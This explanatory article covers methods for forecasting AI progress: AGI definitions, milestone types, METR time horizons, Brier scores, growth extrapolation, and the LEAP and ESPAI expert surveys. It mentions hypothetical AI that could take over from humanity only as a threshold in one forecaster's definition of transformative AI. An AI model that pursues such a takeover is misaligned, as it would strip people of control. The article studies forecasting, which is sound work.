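# Forecasting AI Progress by Milestones in Discovery and Economic Value

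## Milestones, AGI dates and the vocabulary of forecasting

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, when, and with what effect on the world. Its best-known question is when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly an AI that matches people across most mental work. A milestone forecast has a narrower target. A milestone is one stated achievement, such as a proof of a famous conjecture, or one measured level, such as a test score or a company's annual revenue. The forecaster estimates how likely the milestone is by a given year, or how high the figure will be by then. People in the field call both sorts of forecast "timelines", but the two are quite different, as a real AGI date shows.

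### What an AGI date contains

A recent definition of AGI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey run from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The respondents belong to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI experts, forecasters with strong track records and members of the US public. For its AGI question, the survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. First, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, measured against human performance in 2025. Second, running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labor.

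The median expert gave an 80% chance that such a system will exist before 2100 or, more precisely, that most of the panel will agree that it does. If it does come, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters, the panelists with forecasting track records, also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

It is tempting to shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", and that overstates it. The year 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century at all. An 80% chance that it arrives, times a 50% chance that it has done so by 2050, makes 40%. The same sum gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so a person with exactly these views would call AGI as likely as not only at some point after 2050. (The sum is rough, because the panel's medians come from separate answers.)

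The date also depends heavily on the definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, treat AGI as a family of concepts. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of most economically valuable work. Other definitions require a system to match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, or to automate nearly all of AI research. In one 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for one description of machines that can do human work and 2116 for another. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the community's AGI date moved from about 2070 to about 2033 between 2020 and early 2026, but the site's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions do. Sarma and colleagues suspect the bar is lower because the site needs a checkable question, which requires a narrower target, and narrower targets are easier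 to meet. They don't attribute all the disagreement to wording, though, because people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different dates.

Nobody will know for decades whether 2050 was a good answer, but forecasts of milestones can be checked sooner. In the same survey, the institute asked about the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, maintains this measure for software tasks. At an 80% success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel seems to have forecast the level about right but expected it much too late.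 Once 2025 was over, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* could likewise check a whole survey of one-year forecasts, about half of them on benchmarks and the rest on real-world impact.

### Four kinds of milestone

Milestones differ in what must happen for them to count as reached. The simplest kind is a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems. FrontierMath is a benchmark of mathematics problems like those a doctoral student might spend several days solving. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median LEAP expert in 2025 expected the best AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030.

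A second kind of milestone is a task performed under ordinary conditions. In *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023), the software engineer Steve Newman proposed that a robot walk into a random house and do the laundry. It would have to do this in several homes new to both it and its developers, with about as much help as a house-sitter needs.

Discoveries are a third kind of milestone. The standard example is solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Murphy and colleagues asked whether AI would solve one, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040, and the median expert gave a 60% probability.

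The last kind is an economic quantity: revenue, investment, or the share of work that people do with AI. The median expert expected generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024.

A single system can produce a proof or reach a score by succeeding once, perhaps inside the company that built it, but work hours change only when millions of people change how they work. Forecasters call that slower process diffusion, the spread of a capability into actual use. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists, then companies deploy it widely, then it measurably alters society. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first stage and economists the last, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major labor impact until 2045" can both be right. It is unclear how long the gaps between stages will be. American factories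 took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

### What makes a milestone worth forecasting

A good milestone is clear enough that two people with the same facts would agree on whether AI has reached it. People can check it with existing evidence, and it connects to something that matters outside the test. Milestones fail this last condition most often, and Newman describes two ways this happens.

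Some milestones are proxies for abilities that are hard to measure. Researchers wanted to know whether computers could reason, so they asked whether computers could play chess. Computers then mastered chess through mechanical search, without general reasoning. Similarly, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 could pass the bar exam but lacked the memory and reliability that legal practice requires. A closed domain and clear marking scheme make a proxy attractive, but they also leave room for solutions that work nowhere else.

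The other is the degenerate solution, which meets a milestone's wording without achieving what the milestone was meant to capture. For example, a simple program called Racter would have met the milestone "first published book written by a computer" in 1984. A publisher accepted its book, *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, because a computer had written it, and the book had little other merit.

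Newman's remedy is to choose real tasks with economic stakes as milestones. He noticed that self-driving cars kept taking longer than forecasters expected, while AI kept succeeding at artificial tests like chess and the bar exam sooner than expected. One real task and a handful of tests are weak evidence, but they fit the mechanism he describes.

### The basic tools

A median does not show how much forecasters disagree, so a careful report also gives the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the forecasts. For the work-hours question, this range was 9% to 30%, meaning that a quarter of the experts named 9% or less and a quarter named more than 30%. Murphy and colleagues separately asked how uncertain each expert was. The typical expert saw a 25% chance that the true figure would be 9% or lower and a 25% chance that it would exceed 28%. The two ranges happen to be similar here,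 but the first measures disagreement among experts and the second measures a typical expert's uncertainty. The years 2039 and 2065 in the AGI forecast are of the second kind, so they do not show how much the experts disagree.

Resolution is the decision on how a forecasting question came out, under criteria its writers set in advance. Metaculus resolved *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* as "No". The question is about whether a lab has claimed AGI, which anyone can look up, because no one can look up the more interesting matter of whether AGI exists. Even careful wording doesn't always prevent misunderstanding, and Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about AI use in school lessons because so many respondents had misread it.

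Once a question has resolved, the Brier score grades the forecast. Take the probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, square the result, and average over all the questions. Lower is better. Suppose that of two events the first happens and the second does not:

- Forecasts of 90% and 30% score (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, an average of 0.05.
- Forecasts of 50% and 50% score 0.25 and 0.25, an average of 0.25.

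The score rewards calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. It also rewards giving higher probabilities to the events that do occur. Statisticians call this second quality "resolution", as in the instructions to the AI models in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), but from here on the word means only the settling of a question.

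Forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often comparable events have happened before. When LEAP asked its Millennium Prize question in 2025, mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, and AI had solved none. A forecaster who relies on such a record will look accurate for a long time. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) gives the example of a world with a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic or some other catastrophe. Such an event happens about once in 50 years, and until it does, the people who said 0% have the better record. Even afterwards, their Brier scores are only slightly worse. If the catastrophe strikes in year 50, a forecaster who said 0% every year averages 0.0200, and one who said 2% averages 0.0196. A good record from quiet years is therefore little evidence that a forecaster will foresee a sharp change, which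 is much of what people want AI forecasts for.

Three survey projects supply many of the field's numbers. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which polls researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 round, which produced the medians of 2047 and 2116. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and debate their answers. LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025, asks its panel five or six questions roughly every month, and its first three rounds drew 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. "Superforecaster" has a fairly strict meaning in these studies. Most of them finished in the top 2%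 for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest earned the label on a public site for geopolitical questions.

### Vague targets that matter, checkable targets that may not

In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives the best reason for forecasters to keep using the concept of AGI alongside milestones. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers at the bottom can see that they will pass through it, so they pack ropes for the poor visibility, but once they are in the mist they cannot say at which step they entered. Likewise, the concept of AGI is useful for planning ahead, even though it becomes nearly useless at the boundary.

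Ord forecasts "transformative AI", meaning roughly AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He would rather people quoted the interval, because most listeners treat a single year as a deadline and complain if nothing has happened by then.

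A commenter under the essay objected that these thresholds are vague and differ a good deal from one another. People could argue for years over whether AI "could take over", and it is hard to tell the permanently unemployable from the merely unemployed. If the aim is to ground the debate in something measurable, the commenter wrote, these targets will fail just as they come near. Ord agreed that the thresholds are vague but defended using them. He wants to know by when work on AI risk must have had its effect, and he knows of no precise definition that tells him this. If the threshold were "AI systems able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs", a forecaster would need a second forecast to connect that date with the deadline that matters. Worse, the date would depend on the hardest 1% of jobs, which have no bearing on the danger and some of which people may keep for themselves for reasons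 of legal responsibility or personal relationships.

Checkable milestones can also lose their meaning as AI approaches them, which Newman calls self-pollution. He liked the idea of measuring what share of the open requests on public software projects an AI could handle. But once AI can handle a type of request, someone will use it to clear those requests, leaving open the ones AI cannot do, so the measured share stays near zero however good the AI becomes. Counting the closed requests that AI resolved without help avoids part of this problem, but the signal is late and noisy. Job descriptions shift in the same way. Newman thought that only two milestones on his list met every condition: doing the laundry and earning top marks in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition.

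Even so, Ord's reply does not fully answer the commenter. A broad term can miss what people care about as badly as a narrow one can. By the time AI is "better and cheaper than human workers at every task", most of the choices worth preparing for will be in the past. For many plans, it would be more useful to forecast milestones, meaning the order in which lesser capabilities will arrive and the gaps between them, than the date of the last one.

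tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, goes further than Ord and proposes to forecast when people will make the most important decisions about AI, as a spread over years with no single deadline. The two targets come apart. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates the essay borrows, gives roughly even odds that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031. Yet he places only 15% of the importance of decisions before 2029 and 25% in 2029 to 2032, with 20% in the four years after that and 40% later still. Someone who is choosing a degree or a career can use those numbers. Nobody will ever compute a Brier score for them, because no event could show that the 15% should have been 25%.

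## How a milestone forecast is built and why it gives a range

In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he answered one of LEAP's questions. Mayland is a professional superforecaster and a co-author of LEAP's first report. The question was what percentage of US ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles "classified SAE Level 4 or above" will provide in 2027 and in 2030. He defines the question's terms, checks the current figure, chooses a trend, looks for obstacles and then imagines that his forecast was wrong. A complete forecast gives quantiles, which are values that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. The median is the 50% quantile, and LEAP usually asks for the 25% and 75% quantiles as well.

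### What the question counts

Mayland first made sure that he and the question writers meant the same thing by "ride-hailing". He then checked "Level 4", a term from the engineering body SAE, which grades driving automation from 0 to 5. A Level 4 car drives itself with no human ready to take over, but only in certain places or conditions. If SAE redefined the level before 2030, the answer could change without any change on the road. Mayland looked up how stable the definition had been and decided it would probably stay the same.

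LEAP gave its panel a baseline of 0.27% of trips in the last quarter of 2024. Mayland checked the arithmetic and then asked whether the baseline measured the same quantity that would resolve the question. It didn't quite, because the 0.27% covers only Waymo, the driverless taxi company, which is fairly open about its data. Whoever resolves the question will also have to count Tesla, Uber, Lyft and any other company in the business by then, and some of them may publish less.

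The period needs the same check. If the share doubles every year, a fourth-quarter figure of 0.27% becomes 2.2% in the fourth quarter of 2027, but the average for all of 2027 would be about 1.7%.

A poor baseline can affect hundreds of forecasts at once. For its question on work hours, LEAP showed panelists a baseline of 2%, taken from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues used the midpoint, 4.1%, when they wrote up the results. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030, which is nine times the baseline the panel saw but a little over four times the later one. It is hard to know whether the experts would have given higher forecasts if they had seen 4.1% instead.

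### Doubling, tripling and the ceiling

New technologies usually spread along an S-curve. Few people have the thing at first, then it spreads quickly, and growth flattens once nearly everyone who wants it has it. Mayland judged that driverless taxis were at the start of the steep part. From Waymo's figures and a Goldman Sachs analysis he took a doubling every year:

- 2027: 0.27% × 2³ = 2.2%
- 2030: 0.27% × 2⁶ = 17.3%

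These figures match his median forecasts to the decimal. He considered obstacles, including factory capacity, capital and regulation, but did not lower the doubling to account for them. He seems to have treated them mainly as reasons to distrust faster projections.

The median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027, which is what 0.27% would reach if it tripled every year for three years (0.27% × 3³). Mayland suspected that the experts assumed rapid progress in AI would lead directly to rapid progress in driverless cars. He compared AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies have to expand city by city and satisfy each regulator in turn.

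If the driverless share of trips tripled every year, it would pass 100% in the spring of 2030 and reach 197% by the end of that year, so growth has to flatten first. A simple way to account for this ceiling is to triple the odds each year instead of the share, where the odds are the driverless trips divided by all the others. That gives 6.8% at the end of 2027 and 66% at the end of 2030. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' report expected only 20% in 2030. The experts' medians for the two years describe a share that triples each year for three years and then grows by about 40% a year, so they expect growth to slow well before the market is full. (The two medians come from separate answers, so perhaps no single expert believes in exactly this curve.) Mayland's and the experts' forecasts are more than threefold apart for 2027 and quite close for 2030.

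The same numbers can answer the question "when?". The time to reach a target is

years = log(target ÷ baseline) ÷ log(yearly growth factor).

A 10% share is 37 times the baseline. The share would reach that level in 5.2 years (early 2030) if it doubled every year, or in 3.3 years (early 2028) if it tripled. The 100% ceiling hardly matters when the share is this low. Tripling the odds each year instead of the share delays the 10% mark by about a month. Nearly all of the two-year difference comes from the choice of growth rate.

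Mayland then ran a pre-mortem, in which a forecaster supposes the forecast has failed and works out why. His forecast might prove too low if regulators were permissive and Elon Musk turned a large number of existing Teslas into Level 4 taxis almost overnight. It might prove too high if an accident led to a backlash. Mayland stressed how much one flat year matters to exponential growth. If one of the six years has no growth, the 2030 share is 8.6%, and if the share triples in one of them, it is 25.9%. He gave only medians in the interview, but a forecaster who thought the share had about a one-in-four chance of ending below the lower figure, and the same chance of ending above the higher one, could use 9% and 26% as quartiles.

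Most forecasts in a panel survey take less time than this. The median LEAP expert spent 44 minutes on a whole survey and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes, not counting time spent away from the page looking things up.

Some milestones have no curve to extend, so the forecaster needs a base rate. One success in 25 years suggests a chance of about 4% a year. The chance of at least one success within *n* years is then 1 − 0.96ⁿ, which is 18% for 5 years and 46% for 15. Mayland thought even this starting estimate was too high for the Millennium Prize Problems, because mathematicians had been working on them long before 2000.

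### Eight hours on METR's tasks

In its 2026 survey, LEAP asked when an AI would reach a time horizon of 8 hours at an 80% success rate. Like "Level 4", this wording needs careful definition. METR pays skilled contractors to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It runs the AI six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the AI's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 80% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 80%.

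The 8 hours are how long the task would take a person without prior context, such as a new hire. An experienced employee might finish the same work sooner, and the AI may need far less time. Almost all the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result. METR warns that an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do a professional's full day of work.

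The measure can also change while a question is open, a concern Mayland raised about SAE. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated results for 14 of the 33 models it had measured. The new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error. In March, it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

Reaching 8 hours would take log₂(8 ÷ 1.5) = 2.4 doublings from the record of 1.5 hours that stood when the survey opened. It would take log₂(8 ÷ 3.1) = 1.4 doublings from METR's May 8 figure of about 3.1 hours.

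A forecaster can choose from several estimates of the doubling time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. An essay from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that the horizon was growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, so these rates can be used for the 80% question too.

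| Starting point | Doublings needed | Every 7 months | Every 135 days | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours, April 20, 2026 | 2.4 | September 2027 | March 2027 | January 2027 |
| 3.1 hours, May 8, 2026 | 1.4 | February 2027 | November 2026 | October 2026 |

The two rows are eighteen days apart, but their forecast dates differ by three to seven months. The record jumps only when METR measures a better model. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation and doesn't evaluate every model. A forecaster who starts counting just before a jump therefore gets a much later date than one who starts just after it.

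### Which trend to extend

The table assumes each doubling time will last, and forecasters disagree about whether it will. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because companies had begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and the training rewards success. This spending can grow very fast only while it is a small part of the total. An online discussion, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, includes a similar argument that if the extra growth comes from reinforcement learning catching up with older kinds of training, it is a one-time gain that moves the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

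If that is right, the seven-month column is the better guide to distant milestones, even when recent measurements fit the 3.6-month column. The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on METR's November update, still gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

Forecasters usually compromise by aiming between the long-run and recent trends. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, did so in January 2026 and described the result in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The best 50% horizon was then about 5 hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but recent growth looked faster, so Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Reaching 15, 24 or 40 hours in a year would take a doubling time of about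 7.6, 5.3 or 4 months, so the range in effect reflected different views of how fast the trend was. A doubling every 3.6 months would have led to 50 hours, above the 80th percentile.

By early March a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecasts "much too conservative". But a single measurement is weak evidence. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the horizon would take about 13 months to grow from the low end to the high end on the fast trend, or more than two years on the slow one.

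*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes the same compromise. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth that began in 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts were about halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Progress stayed on the fast trend. But the fastest available trend isn't always the right choice. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that the 50% horizon might reach 8 hours by August 2025, and METR measured GPT-5, released that month, at 2 hours and 17 minutes.

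Errors in the human times have little effect on the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the forum user ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves are more sensitive. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about eight months on the slow trend. Such an error is most likely on long tasks, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more in its January set.

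### The latest reading and the panel's medians

Some of the table's dates have already passed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, gives METR's newest results. According to Faisal, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates.

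Faisal gives no success rate for the work-week figure, so the figure doesn't settle a question about the 80% horizon. It is probably the 50% horizon, which METR normally gives first. In the spring, the best 50% horizon was about 12 hours, roughly eight times the best 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. If that ratio still holds, a 50% horizon of a 40-hour work week implies an 80% horizon of about 5 hours.

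A different method gives a higher figure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared models' 80% horizon on real research work inside OpenAI with the METR horizon expected from their scores on a general index of AI capability. The expected METR horizon was 33 times as long. Faisal gives Naam's figure for the real work as 16 minutes, and 33 times 16 minutes is nearly 9 hours. Both methods are rough, but together they suggest that models have either just reached the 8-hour milestone or are a few months away from it. Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9.

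Naam meant the comparison as a warning about the value of such a milestone. If LEAP had asked about 8 hours of real research work at OpenAI, the starting point would have been 16 minutes, almost five doublings short of the milestone.

The panel's median forecasts look late compared with all these dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May survey, the median superforecaster expected the 8-hour milestone in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. Even the slowest trend, counted from the lower starting point, reaches the milestone in September 2027.

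The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implies almost exactly the old rate of doubling every seven months. Reaching 8 hours from there takes only 1.2 more doublings, so if it takes until 2030, each doubling takes about three years. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply in 2027, or they may never have compared the two answers, since asking people for a year can produce a different forecast from asking for a level or a probability.

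### Equal steps on a benchmark

If progress on a benchmark is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Todd reports another mistake that is easy to make with any benchmark score: expecting a similar rise in percentage points each time, so that after a rise from 2% to 4%, a model at 10% would be expected to move to 12%.

Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, and three people forecast what it will be two years after that. The first adds 2 points every six months and gets 12%. The second doubles the score each time and gets 64%, but the same method gives an impossible 128% six months later. The third multiplies the odds by the same factor each time, as in the ride-hailing example, and gets 42%. With this third method, equal steps add the most points near the middle of the scale and few at either end, so a rise from 96% to 98%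 is as big a step as one from 2% to 4%. A benchmark can therefore seem stuck for years and then go from a poor score to a good one within months. Todd overlooked this pattern in some early forecasts, which were much too slow, but had corrected the mistake by the end of 2025.

Equal steps on a logarithmic scale are not necessarily equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed METR's horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. An AI that can do 3-minute tasks is therefore close to doing 30-minute ones, but the next tenfold step, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, is much harder. Some of the growth that forecasters extrapolate came from that easy range. This is a reason for caution about the long-run trend, but less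 so about the growth since 2025, most of which was above 30 minutes.

### From one person's quartiles to a panel's range

To measure how much of a panel's spread is individual uncertainty and how much is disagreement, Murphy and colleagues fit a probability curve to each panelist's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They then pool the curves into a single distribution, known as a mixture. Drawing an outcome from it is like picking a panelist at random and then drawing from that person's curve. A standard result, the law of total variance, splits the spread of the mixture in two:

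total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average individual variance is 5² = 25. The two means each lie 10 points from their average, which adds 10² = 100. The combined forecast's variance is therefore 125, and 80% of it comes from disagreement between the experts, which a range from either one alone would leave out.

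In LEAP, across all the questions that allowed people to express uncertainty, the experts' individual uncertainty made up 49% of the variance and their disagreement 51%. For work hours in 2030, the split was 53% to 47% and the pooled standard deviation was 22 points, with about 16 points from individual uncertainty and 15 from disagreement. (These combine to 22 rather than 31 because standard deviations don't add the way variances do.) The middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%, which is wider than either the range of the experts' medians or the typical expert's own range.

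The range is wider for years further ahead. The pooled standard deviation was 5.7 points for 2025 and 13 for 2027. Disagreement among experts accounted for only 35% of the variance for 2025 and a larger share for 2030. That makes sense if experts all know roughly how much AI is used today but have different theories about how that will change.

The method is weak at the extremes. Half of each panelist's probability lies outside the two quartiles, and the panelist hasn't said how far out it extends. The type of curve the researchers choose determines that, so the pooled distribution is a poor source for claims about a one-in-a-hundred outcome. The pooled distribution also may not be the best forecast. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier work showing that pooling well-calibrated forecasts in this way produces a forecast that is not well calibrated. It is typically too wide, because the method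 counts all disagreement as uncertainty about the world, when some of it comes from panelists knowing different things.

### Why dates have a long late tail

Ranges for arrival dates usually stretch further on the late side, partly because time is distance divided by speed. Slowing down by a given amount adds more time than speeding up by the same amount saves. Suppose a forecaster thinks the driverless share of trips will double once a year, give or take half a doubling. At one doubling a year, the share takes 5.2 years from late 2024 to reach 10%. At one and a half doublings it takes 3.5 years, and at half a doubling it takes 10.4. The milestone could therefore come 1.7 years earlier than the central estimate or 5.2 years later, even though the uncertainty about speed is the same in both directions.

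Base rates produce the same shape. With a 4% chance each year, the quartiles for the first success are about 7, 17 and 34 years, so the upper quartile is much further from the median than the lower one. The experts' AGI quartiles are also uneven, at 11 years before the median and 15 years after it. In a distribution like this, the most likely year comes before the median. Todd makes this point about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that used its writers' most likely dates, which were earlier than their medians.

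The far end of the tail includes the chance that the milestone never arrives. Growth may stop short of the target. In 2025, LEAP experts on average gave a 28% chance to a scenario in which AI progress levels off near where it then stood. The available tests may also be unable to measure the milestone. From May 2026, METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so an AI could have passed a 100-hour milestone without anyone being able to show it.

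A real chance that the milestone never arrives also limits which numbers a forecaster can give. Someone who puts that chance at 30% has no 75th-percentile year to report, because the probability of arrival never rises above 70%. There is no average arrival date if "never" has any probability. There is still a median as long as the milestone is more likely than not to arrive someday, which is one reason surveys report medians. LEAP avoids this problem in its AGI question by asking for the chance of arrival separately.

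## Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which makes the survey the longest record of what people in the field expected. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, according to *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' announcement of the 2024 results. Those results came out only in 2026, when AI had already done some of the things respondents had thought were decades away.

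### Who answers

AI Impacts writes to every researcher it can reach who published at certain leading venues in the previous year. Through 2022 these venues were NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the added venues held similar opinions to the rest, so the change probably doesn't distort comparisons between survey rounds.

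According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team behind the 2023 survey wrote to about 20,000 people, offered them $50 for completing it and sent many reminders. 15% took part. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong opinions about AI risk would have no special reason to accept.

A 15% response rate still leaves room for doubt about the results. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who aren't worried about AI had never opened the survey and would have answered differently. AI Impacts replies that a later, 50% larger survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 4%. It adds that about 95% of the people who answered at least one ESPAI question reached the end, so few left when they saw what the survey was about. It also notes that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human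 machines before gave the same median chance as everyone else, 5%, of human extinction or something similarly bad.

That last check concerns risk and is only weak evidence about dates. AI Impacts also looked up who had not responded, which provides some more direct evidence about dates. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. They also expected human-level AI 11 years sooner than the others did, according to the 2024 preprint of the results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. If anything, uneven participation made the survey's dates slightly too late. Even if half of all invitees had studied in Asia, correcting for their lower response rate would move the date by less than a year.

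### Turning three answers into a curve

The 2023 round covered 39 tasks, from folding laundry to solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Each respondent was asked about four, so each task received about 250 estimates. A task counted as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to, even if nobody had done it yet.

For each task, a respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's answers and pool the curves, much as LEAP does. Their curve is a gamma distribution, which has a long late tail. The headline date is the year in which the respondents' average probability reaches 50%.

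That date may differ from what a typical respondent thinks. If three people give an event a 2%, 10% and 90% chance by some year, the average is 34%, although the middle person said 10%. Averaging the years instead would be much worse. When AI Impacts asked how long it would be until there was an even chance that machines could do every occupation, the median answer was 70 years, but some people entered enormous numbers, which raised the mean to about 784,000 years.

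These figures come from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data that AI Impacts published. It also found that the fitted curves usually can't match all three of a respondent's points, because a gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Using curves that pass through all three points hardly changed the combined result, so the poor fit affects individual forecasts much more than the combined one.

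The published charts can also mislead readers about how much respondents disagree. The narrow band around the average curve is a 95% confidence interval for the average. With so many respondents, that band would be narrow even if they disagreed widely. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks half the respondents for the year by which a milestone will have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. It asks the other half for the probability that the milestone will be feasible within a given number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. Each person gets the same style of question throughout. If people had a settled view and reported it faithfully, the style would not affect their answers.

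The difference is large. The table gives the median 2023 answers, as Adamczewski reports them, for the survey's two broadest milestones, which are machines that can do every task and machines that can do every occupation.

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
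| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

Researchers asked to name a year gave a median of 20 years until AI had an even chance of being able to do "every task". Those asked for probabilities gave a median of only 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years. Forecasts for milestones that sound more concrete also depended on the form of the question. Researchers asked for probabilities gave a median 50% chance that AI could replace retail salespeople by 2043, while about 85% of those asked for years expected even odds by then.

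The combined curves differ about as much. For "every task" in 2023, they reached 50% after 17 years among people who named years and after 34 years among people who named probabilities. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported 29 and 46 years for the 2022 round. The two styles were 17 years apart in both rounds, and the expected wait shortened by 12 years in each. It is hard to say from ESPAI when researchers expected such machines, but their expectations fairly clearly moved a long way in little more than a year.

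AI Impacts gives the two styles equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. Asking for a year doesn't always produce earlier answers, and it seems to have produced later ones when LEAP asked its experts about the 8-hour time horizon.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

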